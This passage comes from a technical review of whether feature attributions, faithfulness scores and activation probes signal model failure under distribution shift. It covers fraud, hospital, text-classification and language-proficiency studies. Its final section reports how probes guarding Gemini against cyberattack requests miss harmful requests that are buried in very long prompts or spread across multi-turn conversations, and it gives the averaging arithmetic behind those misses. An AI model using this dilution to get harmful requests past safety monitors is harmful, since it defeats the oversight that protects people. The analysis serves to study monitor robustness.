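Mougan and colleagues report this pattern in a simulation too, and say that the model consisted of gradient-boosted decision trees. That is hard to believe, because decision trees treat a value outside the training range like the nearest value inside it. When the first number is above 1 and the second is below 1, the trees would output about 2 for every row, while the right answers run from 1 to 3. The reported result is consistent with a linear model. With trees, the attributions would still shift, but the predictions would fail at the same time. The same attribution shift on the same data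 can therefore be a false alarm for one model and a correct warning for another.

### Comparisons with simpler detectors

Mougan and colleagues compared their detector with seven others in two experiments. In the first, the target was X₁X₂ + X₃, and they gradually increased the correlation between X₁ and X₂. In the second, they tested an income model on data with a growing share of people from an ethnic group absent from its training data. The table shows the correlation between each detector's output and the size of the shift, where 1 is perfect.

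| What the detector compares | Growing correlation | Growing share of a new group (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, by Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Predictions, by Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Order of features by importance | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.74 |
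| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Inputs, by Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution must move to become the other, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Explanations did well in both experiments, but so did the Wasserstein distance between predictions, which takes much less compute.

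The mathematics suggests why the two were so close. For a model f = x₁x₂ whose features are independent and average zero in the reference data, knowing only one feature leaves the expected output at 0. The Shapley value of the first feature is therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,(x_1x_2 - 0) + \tfrac12\,(0 - 0) = \tfrac12\,x_1x_2,$$

and the second feature's is the same. Each attribution is half the prediction, so the attributions contain nothing that the prediction does not. Mougan and colleagues show that attributions from such a model reveal a correlation of 0.2 that tests on the separate inputs miss. But the average prediction also rises from 0 to 0.2, so a check of the predictions should reveal it as well.

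The classifier on inputs may have scored only 0.18 because it was linear. The researchers used logistic regression for their own detector in this experiment. If they also used it on the raw inputs, it would have missed the change, because a linear classifier cannot detect a change in the correlation between features when each feature's own distribution stays the same. A more flexible classifier could have detected it.

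The detector responds to the model as well as to the data. In an experiment that varied the model's complexity but kept the shift the same, deeper decision trees showed explanation shift, but very shallow ones did not.

### Why a detected shift need not reduce accuracy

Both experiments measured how well a detector tracks the size of a shift, not how well it tracks the loss of accuracy. Mougan and colleagues also made more modest claims over time. In the first version of their paper, from 2022, they wrote that explanation shift could be a better indicator of changes in predictive performance than existing techniques. By 2023, they claimed only that it was better at detecting out-of-distribution behaviour. In the 2025 journal version, they state explicitly that the method cannot predict a loss of performance.

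For example, a hypothetical lender's model is right for 95 percent of salaried applicants and 75 percent of self-employed ones. If the self-employed share rises from 10 to 50 percent, accuracy falls from 93 to 85 percent. If the share instead falls from 50 to 10 percent, accuracy rises from 85 to 93 percent. The detector gives the same AUC in both cases because it compares the same two applicant pools and measures how much they differ, not which one is harder for the model.

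Attribution drift can miss a drop in accuracy even when we know which group used to be harder to predict, because a concept shift can lower accuracy without changing any attribution. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels need an extra assumption to rule out such cases.

### A fraud detector over four periods

Ozechi measured both faithfulness and detection on real card payments, using the first 60 percent (354,324 payments) as training data and dividing the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 payments each.

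The fraud detector was an Isolation Forest, which never sees fraud labels. It cuts the data at random values of random features until each payment is alone. Unusual payments need fewer cuts, so they get a higher anomaly score. The explanation method, ExIFFI, follows a payment through these cuts and credits the feature used at each one with

$$\lambda_k = \frac{|X_k|}{|X_{k+1}|},$$

the number of training payments before the cut divided by the number left on this payment's side of it. A cut that leaves 10 payments out of 1,000 earns its feature 100 points, and one that leaves 500 earns it 2.

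The table shows the fixed Isolation Forest's results on the faithfulness test described earlier, which replaces the five top-ranked features with their training medians. It also gives the fraud rate and two other measurements from the same windows. The random forest was a separate classifier that, unlike the Isolation Forest, learned from fraud labels.

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
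| Fraud rate | 4.32% | 3.49% | 3.13% | 3.75% |
| Features whose distribution had shifted | 54% | 70% | 61% | 65% |
| Score change after replacing the top five features | 3.49% | 3.37% | 3.27% | 3.17% |
| Random forest: change in AUC since training, in points | +2.7 | +1.3 | −0.4 | +0.9 |

From the first window to the last, faithfulness fell by 9.1 percent, the Isolation Forest's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the area under its precision-recall curve fell by 46 percent. (Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraud that the detector flags.) Detection fell further than faithfulness, though the two scales are not directly comparable. The order of the features stayed largely stable, so monitoring only the ranking might well have missed the decline.

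The study cannot show whether explanations or behaviour began to degrade first. It has only four time windows, all after the training period, so it does not measure normal variation on familiar data. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Wu, 2026), which used the same dataset for another purpose, reports that it covers about six months. Each window therefore probably covers two or three weeks, and the study could not detect a lead of several days.

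The lower fraud rate explains a little of the loss in detection. When fraud is rarer, a larger share of flagged payments are false alarms, even if the detector is as good as before. If precision and recall were both 0.27 in the first window, and the detector kept flagging the same share of fraudulent and of honest payments, the lower fraud rate in the last window would reduce F1 only to about 0.255. The precision-recall area of a random detector equals the fraud rate, which fell by 13 percent, not 46.

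The models that Ozechi retrained on one window each raise a more serious problem. The Isolation Forest trained on the last window had a faithfulness of 3.06 percent on the first window and 2.89 percent on the last, so its explanations were less faithful on the data it was trained on than on older data it had never seen. Every retrained model also detected less fraud in the last window than in the first. The later payments were probably harder for this kind of detector regardless of its training data, so it is doubtful that distribution shift caused either decline.

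The random forest showed no significant loss, although more than half the features had shifted in every window. An alarm based on inputs would have been false for this model. Ozechi did not compute explanations for it, so the study doesn't show whether an alarm based on attributions would also have been false. It is also hard to say how far these results generalise, because the study used one dataset, one kind of detector and one explanation method.

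Old explanations lose some of their value when the model changes. Ozechi retrained the detector on all the data up to each window. The features in the original model's explanations had 72 to 77 percent as much effect on the retrained model's score as the features in its own explanations, and this share did not shrink over time. Anyone who updates a model should therefore recompute its explanations; otherwise, a monitor may compare new data with an outdated reference.

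### Emergency admissions during Covid-19

An older hospital study seems at first to show attributions changing before performance fell. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 2019 visits to Southampton's emergency department to predict which patients would need admission, then followed it week by week to the end of April 2020. Its AUC was 0.856 before the first national lockdown, on 23 March 2020, and 0.826 afterwards.

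Duckworth and colleagues scaled each patient's absolute Shapley values to sum to 1 so that they could compare weeks with different admission rates. Three features clearly became more important before and during the lockdown: breathing rate, mode of arrival, and a triage category that describes the complaint. Weekly AUC did not drop significantly in the first weeks of March. They suggest that tracking attributions could prompt retraining before performance falls significantly, but they set no alarm threshold and did not measure how far in advance attributions would warn of a fall.

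The apparent lead may come from the imprecision of the weekly AUC. The 95 percent interval for the AUC over the five and a half weeks after lockdown, based on 4,726 visits, ran from 0.814 to 0.837. A single week had about 850 visits, so its interval would be more than twice as wide, roughly 0.027 either way. The AUC fell by 0.030 in total, so a weekly curve could hardly have shown the drop even if it had begun on the first day.

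The importance of breathing rate had already peaked in December 2019, probably because of the flu season, while the model's performance was stable. Duckworth and colleagues see this as useful, since a hospital could learn early that a respiratory illness is spreading. For someone who wants to know whether the model is failing, though, it would have been close to a false alarm.

Whether the model got worse also depends on the measure. Its average precision rose during the pandemic because a larger share of the patients who still came needed admission.

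### What averages and rankings miss

Later work gives clearer counterexamples. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added noise to several datasets, or randomly rescaled and shifted their features, and compared the ranking of features by average Shapley value before and after the change. The table shows four of their results, with AUC out of 100.

| Data, change and model | AUC before and after | Ranking of features |
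|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, noise, random forest | 94.7 to 84.6 | Same top five in the same order |
| Spending survey, rescaling, boosted trees | 85.4 to 79.5 | Same top five in the same order |
| Spending survey, rescaling, random forest | 87.0 to 86.6 | Same top ten, but only two in their old places |
| Spending survey, noise, random forest | 87.0 to 87.0 | Same top five in the same order |

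An alarm based on the order of the top features would have missed the first two failures and gone off for the third change, which did almost no harm. In the fourth case it would correctly have stayed silent, while a classifier that compared the inputs raised an alarm on every batch.

Zafar and colleagues also studied a natural shift by training models on spending data from 2017 to 2019 and testing them on data from 2020. The random forest lost 1.4 points of AUC, and its top five features stayed the same. The boosted trees lost 2.7 points, and one of their top five features changed.

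These results are evidence against using attribution rankings more than against using attributions in general. Mougan and colleagues show that if every input to a linear model rises by the same amount, each attribution can shift while the ranking stays the same. They describe Amazon's monitoring method as comparing these rankings. Their own detector uses the full distribution of attributions and might have caught some of the failures that Zafar and colleagues found, but nobody has tested this.

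Zafar and colleagues propose combining several signals and calling for an audit if any of them changes. This rule flagged all 22 of their runs, including the one in which performance stayed the same. They acknowledge that they did not test its false alarm rate.

Overall averages can also hide harm to one group. In data on criminal defendants, Zafar and colleagues perturbed the age and race features of a model that predicts reoffending. Accuracy fell by about four points in both the protected and the privileged group, but the rate of false accusations rose from 38 to 70 percent in the protected group and from 10 to 36 percent in the privileged group. Age was not among the top five features before or after the perturbation, so the feature ranking did not reveal the problem.

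Attributions for rare events such as fraud can drift while the average across all cases changes little. Wu trained a fraud model on three months of synthetic card payments and tracked its attributions over the next 21 months. The average distance between one month's importance scores and the next month's was 0.012 for all payments and 0.057 for fraudulent ones.

Part of that gap is sampling noise. Wu used up to 2,000 payments a month for the overall figure, but there were only 258 to 592 frauds. When Wu reduced the overall sample to 1,000, its distance rose to 0.017, about as much as expected from noise alone. Extending that trend to a few hundred payments gives a distance of 0.02 to 0.03, so the real difference is probably closer to twofold than fivefold. Separating out frauds also requires labels, which arrive late, so Wu also tracked the 1 percent of payments with the highest scores, where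 the distance was 0.043. Wu did not compare any of these distances with the model's monthly performance.

### Tracing a loss to the features that shifted

Other methods use attributions to diagnose problems rather than predict them, which may be a better use. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses changes in Shapley values to look for the causes of drift in supply-chain forecasts. *ShapShift* (2026) explains changes in a model's predictions, whether or not those changes are errors. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) identifies the features behind a change in the model's risk, or expected error. Measuring that error requires correct answers, so this approach is suited to explaining a failure rather than warning of one.

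Decker and colleagues try to do without new labels. Their method, XPE, pairs each new row with a similar old row by finding the cheapest way to turn one dataset into the other. It assumes that both rows in a pair have the same correct answer, y. For any set K of features, it then builds a hybrid row that takes the features in K from the new row and the rest from the old one, and computes the model's loss L, a measure of its error:

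$$v(K) = L\big(f(x^{\text{new}}_{K},\, x^{\text{old}}_{\text{rest}}),\, y\big).$$

Shapley values of v divide the change in loss among the features. If the loss is 0.2 on the old row and 0.9 on the new one, the features' shares add up to 0.7. A feature can shift a lot and still get a share of zero if its shift does not affect the loss. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumption about labels. Decker and colleagues prove that if the shift changes the probabilities of the correct answers by at most ε, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the estimated average loss is off by at most 2ε.

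They also tested whether plain changes in attributions identify the features that cause the harm. In four tabular datasets, they deleted a quarter of the values in one column and filled the gaps with the column's average. For each of two models per dataset, they compared the change in that column's attribution with the change in loss, row by row. The correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.10, so the size of an attribution change was almost useless for predicting the harm. XPE did somewhat better, with correlations from 0.03 to 0.43, but only one of the eight was above 0.12.

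## Do explanations of text classifiers become less faithful on new domains?

Text classifiers usually become less accurate on new domains, but the measured faithfulness of their explanations rises in some cases and falls in others. Some of these changes come from the faithfulness tests, whose scores also depend on text length and on how the classifier handles missing words.

A feature attribution scores each word in a text, and the top-scoring words serve as highlights. These highlights depend on the domain the classifier was trained on. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) gives the example of a grocery review that begins "Delicious and at a good price". A classifier trained on grocery reviews put most weight on "delicious", while two trained on reviews of music and instruments relied on "good" and "would recommend". Each set of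 highlights may be faithful to its own classifier. Testing this requires removing words and checking how the classifier's prediction changes.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Highlights are sufficient if the classifier gives the same answer when given only the highlighted words, and comprehensive if its answer changes when those words are removed. For example, suppose a classifier labels "The soup was cold and awful" negative, and the highlights are "cold" and "awful". They are sufficient if the classifier still labels those two words alone negative, and comprehensive if it no longer labels "The soup was and" negative.

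Write x for the full text, R for the highlighted words, x∖R for the rest, ∅ for an empty text, and p for the probability of the label ŷ that the classifier gave the full text. Chrysostomou and Aletras start from

$$S(R) = 1 - \max\big(0,\ p(\hat y|x) - p(\hat y|R)\big)$$

and rescale it so that an empty text scores 0:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{S(R) - S(\varnothing)}{1 - S(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ p(\hat y|x) - p(\hat y|x\setminus R)\big)}{1 - S(\varnothing)}.$$

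Suppose the probability of "negative" is 0.95 for the full text, 0.50 for an empty one, 0.80 for the highlights alone and 0.70 for the text without them. The full text raises the probability by 0.45 over the empty one. The highlights alone raise it by 0.30, so sufficiency is 0.30/0.45 = 0.67. Removing them from the full text lowers it by 0.25, so comprehensiveness is 0.25/0.45 = 0.56. Higher is better for both. Chrysostomou and Aletras average each score over highlights that cover 2, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a simpler version that counts only whether the answer changes.

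### Accuracy fell while the scores often rose

Chrysostomou and Aletras trained a separate BERT classifier on each of six review datasets: film reviews from SST (single sentences) and IMDB, business reviews from Yelp, and Amazon reviews of digital music, groceries and musical instruments. They tested each classifier on its own dataset and on two related ones, which gave twelve changes of domain. F1 fell in all twelve, by 0.1 to 10.7 points.

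They compared five attribution methods. The best was scaled attention, which multiplies BERT's attention weight for a word by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. The others were plain attention, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, and DeepLift, which compares the network's activations with those on a blank input. They also highlighted words at random as a baseline.

In many cases, faithfulness seemed to rise on new domains, although it was expected to fall along with accuracy. The table shows the results for the classifier trained on Yelp and tested on SST.

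| Classifier trained on Yelp | Tested on Yelp | Tested on SST |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 96.9 | 86.8 |
| Sufficiency, scaled attention | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Sufficiency, random highlights | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Margin over random | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The third row shows that the higher scores do not mean the explanations improved as the classifier got worse. Random highlights contain no information about what the classifier used, so their rise of 0.18 must come from the texts or from the classifier's response to fragments. This exceeds the rise of 0.13 for scaled attention. On SST, almost any handful of words recovered much of the classifier's confidence, and choosing them by attribution helped less than before. Two of the five methods, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, did no better than random highlights there. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend relying on an attribution method in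 a new domain only if it beats random highlights.

The margin does not always shrink, though. The published scores for the 60 comparisons (five methods across twelve changes of domain) break down as follows.

| Change from familiar to new domain | Rose | Fell | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 21 | 33 | 6 |
| Sufficiency minus random | 21 | 30 | 9 |
| Comprehensiveness | 41 | 17 | 2 |
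| Comprehensiveness minus random | 21 | 31 | 8 |

The misleading increases were mostly in comprehensiveness, and about half of them disappear after subtracting the random score. Random comprehensiveness rose in ten of the twelve shifts, so deleting arbitrary words affected the classifier's predictions more in the new domain. This could be because the classifier has less margin for error on unfamiliar text.

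The remaining differences lean slightly towards lower faithfulness, but the 60 comparisons are not independent, because all five methods explain the same classifiers. For scaled attention, the margin over random rose in six shifts, fell in five and stayed level in one, on both tests. The result can also depend on whether one subtracts the random score or divides by it. When the digital music classifier was applied to groceries, scaled attention's comprehensiveness rose from 0.19 to 0.25 above the random score, but fell from 2.5 to 2.2 times the random score.

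### What else moves the scores

Text length may explain part of the pattern. Among SST, Yelp and IMDB, the margin for scaled attention rose in all three shifts to longer texts and fell in all three shifts to shorter ones, on both tests. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) used samples with a median length of 19 words in SST, 52 in Yelp and 132 in IMDB. Ten percent of the median text is therefore about two words in SST but 13 in IMDB, enough to cover several statements of the same opinion. Three collections are too few to rule out other explanations. But if length is responsible, a monitor that tracked these scores could raise an alarm just because customers started writing shorter reviews.

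Faithfulness scores also depend on how many words a classifier relies on. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Each input contributes exactly its weight, so we can give both models perfect explanations. We then remove the inputs one at a time, most important first, and average the total drop in output after each step. The drops for the first model are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second they are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second explanation is no more faithful than the first and scores higher only because its model relies mostly on one input.

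A random baseline does not correct this. Removing the inputs in random order gives an average loss of 0.625 for both models, so one perfect explanation beats chance by 0.125 and the other by 0.275. Edin and colleagues instead find the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the words could reach, and rescale:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

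Both perfect explanations then score 1. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one real classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. The limits also vary between inputs. If a classifier relies on more words in a new domain, comprehensiveness can fall even though the highlights are just as good, much as in Ozechi's fraud data. Edin and colleagues list Chrysostomou and Aletras among eleven studies whose comparisons may mislead for this reason, but they did not recalculate that study's scores for new domains. Ranking classifiers by such scores before deployment has the same problem.

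The mix of labels also affects measured faithfulness. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, point out that removing words from an inoffensive comment rarely makes it toxic. They blanked out words in order of importance in a collection of mostly inoffensive comments. With a classifier built on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the predicted label never changed for 86 percent of the comments. With BERT, which was about as accurate, the figure was 9 percent.

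### A later study that found the opposite

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, tested a training method called REGEX on the same six collections. They report that sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores were both higher on familiar domains than on new ones, except for the classifier trained on Yelp. Their published values for scaled attention support this more for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness.

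| Trained on → tested on | Sufficiency: plain BERT | Sufficiency: REGEX | Comprehensiveness: plain BERT | Comprehensiveness: REGEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST → SST | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| SST → Yelp | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| SST → IMDB | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Yelp → Yelp | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Yelp → SST | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

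Comprehensiveness changed in the same direction in both studies for three of the four shifts shown here, but sufficiency did so for only one shift. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the classifiers were trained differently. REGEX penalises a classifier for changing its output when the input changes slightly, pulls its attention towards the words that Integrated Gradients scores highly, and blanks out the least important words in the training texts. A REGEX classifier has therefore been trained on texts with gaps, while plain BERT is first given such texts in the test.

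Crothers and colleagues show that a classifier can behave erratically when words are blanked out of a text. One classifier was 99 percent confident that a film-review excerpt was positive. Blanking out the three most important words lowered its confidence to 72 percent, but blanking out two more raised it to 95 percent. If REGEX makes classifiers steadier on such texts, random highlights should also give steadier scores, and in the Yelp example they did. With REGEX, random sufficiency went from 0.35 on Yelp to 0.33 on SST, whereas with plain BERT it rose from 0.23 to 0.41. The margin over random fell in both studies, from 0.47 to 0.43 with REGEX and from 0.09 to 0.04 without it.

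The levels in the two studies are not strictly comparable. Li and colleagues averaged over highlights of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the text. Chrysostomou and Aletras used a slightly different set of lengths, yet the two studies report identical figures for plain BERT.

### Drift over time

These abrupt changes of domain cannot show whether explanations or accuracy degraded first. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) came closer to answering this in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*. They trained BERT on six collections of dated texts and tested it on texts from the training period and two later periods. They expected faithfulness to fall with accuracy, because a less accurate classifier should also be less confident.

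Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy declined from period to period on news articles and on two collections of Amazon reviews. They tried eight attribution methods and divided each method's sufficiency score by that of a random attribution. These scores declined along with accuracy for only one method on the news articles and only two on the Amazon reviews, and showed no pattern for the others. Two later periods are too few to tell when a decline began, but an alarm based on sufficiency would have missed the loss of accuracy with most of these methods.

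### Models that answer from selected words alone

In a select-then-predict model, one part selects words from the text as highlights, and a second part predicts the label from those words alone. The highlights are therefore faithful to the second part by design and don't need to be tested for this afterwards. The first part still reads the whole text, so an unselected word can affect which words it selects. The remaining question is how much accuracy such a model loses in a new domain.

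Chrysostomou and Aletras tested two designs. HardKuma trains a word selector and a classifier together. FRESH takes the top words from an ordinary classifier's attributions and trains a new classifier on them. In 9 of the 12 domain shifts, HardKuma's F1 did not differ significantly from that of a similar network that read the full text. For FRESH with its two best attribution methods, there was no significant difference from the full-text model in 5 of the 12.

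With only five training runs per model, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The full-text network also sometimes performed poorly. When trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, it scored 41.0 on a two-label task, while HardKuma scored 47.2.

FRESH's score also fell sharply in one case. Trained on Yelp with words from scaled attention, it scored 94.0 on Yelp but 59.3 on SST, where the full-text classifier still scored 86.8. The sufficiency of scaled attention rose from 0.32 to 0.45 on the same shift. The short sentences may again be part of the reason, since FRESH received only a fifth of each, or about four words. With highlights from a REGEX classifier, though, it scored 82.0 on SST.

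Zhao and colleagues found a similar conflict. DeepLift's highlights had lower sufficiency than those of input times gradient, yet a classifier trained on the words DeepLift highlighted agreed with the full-text classifier more often. On recent Yelp reviews, agreement was about 80 percent for DeepLift and 55 percent for input times gradient. They conclude that sufficiency is not a trustworthy measure of faithfulness, even without a distribution shift.

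### Explanations that language models write themselves

We do not know whether the pattern holds for larger language models. Recent studies examine the explanations a model writes for its own answers, but none of the studies below measures how faithful the same model's explanations are on both familiar and new domains.

The closest study is Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They asked two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to classify a text and then name the word that mattered most. They blanked out that word and counted the explanation as faithful if the answer changed. The answer changed in 12 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the task and the model. These rates are less bad than they seem, because on the sentiment task even the word with the largest measured influence changed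 the answer only 30 to 34 percent of the time.

Doi and colleagues then trained the models to name these influential words. On the sentiment task, the smaller model's score rose from 0.12 to 0.30. The improvement carried over to tasks outside the training data when the models listed words, but not when they rewrote the text themselves. This result shows how far the benefit of training extends, but it doesn't show whether explanations get worse as accuracy falls. Limiting the models to one word was sensible because *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that some measures of faithfulness are highly sensitive to the length of the explanation.

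In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) compared explanations on familiar and new data, but they measured plausibility rather than faithfulness. They trained models to judge whether one text supports another and to explain the judgment, then tested them on 19 new datasets. A second model scored each explanation by how acceptable people would probably find it. The table shows two versions of OLMo-7B.

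| Training data | F1: familiar → new | Acceptability: familiar → new |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (short sentences) | 82.8 → 54.3 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| e-FEVER (fact-checking) | 58.9 → 59.9 | 0.37 → 0.31 |

In the first row, acceptability and F1 fell together, partly because of how acceptability was scored. The second model judged every explanation against the correct label, so a good explanation of a wrong answer would probably score badly. The second row is more interesting because acceptability fell although F1 did not. Longer texts may be the reason, since acceptability was lowest on the datasets with the longest documents.

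Explanations may also differ when the model's answer is wrong. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) compared explanations by the language model DeepSeek-R1 with the words a simple linear classifier relied on. When DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, its explanations mentioned more words that counted against the linear classifier's label. But if the linear classifier was right, any explanation supporting DeepSeek-R1's wrong answer would tend to cite those words, whether or not it was faithful. The study also involved no distribution shift.

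Researchers also disagree about how to test such explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit them, partly because a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation helps another model predict its behaviour on related inputs. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Repeating that test on familiar and new domains would show whether explanations become less helpful as accuracy falls.

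## Do probes of internal activations fail before the model does?

Probes often become much less accurate on new kinds of data. But most studies that found this did not measure the model's own performance on the same data, so they can't show which failed first. In some of them, the probe's training or design probably caused the drop in accuracy, rather than any change in the model.

A property probe, like the animal probe on the wildlife classifier, detects a property of the input, while an error probe predicts whether the classifier's answer will be right. If the error probe fails under distribution shift, the classifier's owner loses that warning just when errors may be increasing.

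### How researchers train and test a probe

To train a probe, researchers run labelled inputs through the finished model, which stays unchanged, and save the activations from one layer. A text produces one activation vector per token (a word or part of a word), so they usually average these vectors or keep only the last one. The linear probe's output is again p = σ(w·z + b), where z is the resulting vector.

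Training looks for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss over n examples with labels yᵢ of 0 or 1, as Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, describe for detectors of harmful prompts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big].$$

If the label is 1, the loss is 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.30 for a prediction of 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the loss most. A mass-mean probe uses the average activations of the two classes, μ₁ and μ₀, instead of minimizing a loss. It scores an input with activations z as θ·z, where θ = μ₁ − μ₀.

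A probe's result can depend heavily on the layer it is trained on. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for every layer and for several token positions at the end of the prompt. They chose the probe that did best on validation data and tested it once on held-out questions.

An ordinary test uses new examples from the same source as the training data. To test a probe under distribution shift, researchers keep w and b fixed and apply the probe to data from another source. They can tell whether the probe or the model loses more accuracy by measuring both on familiar and on shifted data. To tell which fails first, they also need to increase the shift in steps.

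### A probe can fail while the model stays the same

A probe usually has far less training data than the model had, so data can be new to the probe without being new to the model. The probe may also have learned a cue that happened to correlate with the property it was meant to detect in its few thousand training examples.

Suppose the wildlife classifier's activations contain two numbers for each photo. One is a, which is +1 if there is an animal and −1 if there is not. The other is 2c, where c is +1 at night and −1 by day. Half the probe's training photos show an animal, and c matches a in 90 percent of them, because most of the animals came at night and most of the empty photos were taken by day, when moving grass set off the camera. The average activations are (1, 1.6) for photos with an animal and (−1, −1.6) for empty ones. That makes θ = (2, 3.2), and the mass-mean score is

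$$\theta\cdot z = 2a + 6.4c.$$

The second term always outweighs the first, so this probe detects night rather than animals. It is right for 90 percent of photos from familiar cameras, but for only 50 percent from a new camera where photos with animals and empty photos are equally common by day and by night. If the classifier uses only a, its accuracy is unchanged.

Logistic regression, which fits w and b with the loss above, would do better in this example because a separates the two classes perfectly. But it too will rely on the cue if the activations represent the time of day more cleanly than they represent the property. The classifier can also fail before the probe does. An animal probe can keep working while the classifier starts to label badgers as foxes, because the error arises in a later step that the probe doesn't measure.

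### Language proficiency

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) found that probes lost much of their accuracy on language learners' essays from collections they had not been trained on. The study used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, and each essay had a proficiency level from A1 (beginner) to C (advanced). The researchers trained five kinds of probe on seven embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for uses such as search. They tested the probes first on new essays from the same collections as the training essays, and then on a whole collection withheld from training.

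They scored the probes by quadratic weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

where O_ij is the number of essays of level i that the probe put at level j, and E_ij is the number one would expect if its predictions had the same overall mix but no relation to the true levels. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Missing by two levels costs four times as much as missing by one.

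| | Familiar collections | Withheld collection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 | 35% |
| Model that uses three surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 | 25% |

The paper reports a 37.9 percent drop in the probes' score, but its averages give 35.4 percent. The surface features were essay length, average sentence length and average word length. A model using only these features, without activations, also lost a quarter of its score, and the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

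Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features specific to each collection, such as its language and topics. Exam topics often differ by level, so a probe can predict the level from the topic, a shortcut similar to the night-time cue.

Some of the loss may come from the data rather than the probes. One collection sets each essay's level by averaging three raters' scores, and another uses the level of the course the learner was attending. If two collections would give the same essay different levels, even a perfect probe would score lower on one of them. Kappa also tends to be low when levels vary little, and 775 of the 806 Italian essays are at A2 or B1.

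The study did not measure how well the embedding models performed their own tasks on the withheld essays, so it does not show whether the probe failed before the models did. There is no particular reason to think the models were failing, since the withheld essays, though new to the probe, may have been ordinary for the models.

### Long prompts and long conversations

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but not on very long prompts. They made long harmful prompts by placing a harmful request before, after or among large collections of code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

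The researchers used three probes of Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to classify requests, and also prompted the model itself to classify the same requests. The table compares the results.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, harmless long prompts | False alarms, harmless multi-turn security talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
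| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Probe the researchers selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The averaging probe's collapse on long prompts is mostly arithmetic. Its score is

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j,$$

with xⱼ for the activations at token j. Suppose every harmful token scores +4 and every ordinary one −1. A prompt with 50 of each averages +1.5. Put the same 50 harmful tokens among 900,000 ordinary ones, and the average is −0.9997. The harmful tokens score exactly what they did before, but they no longer affect the total.

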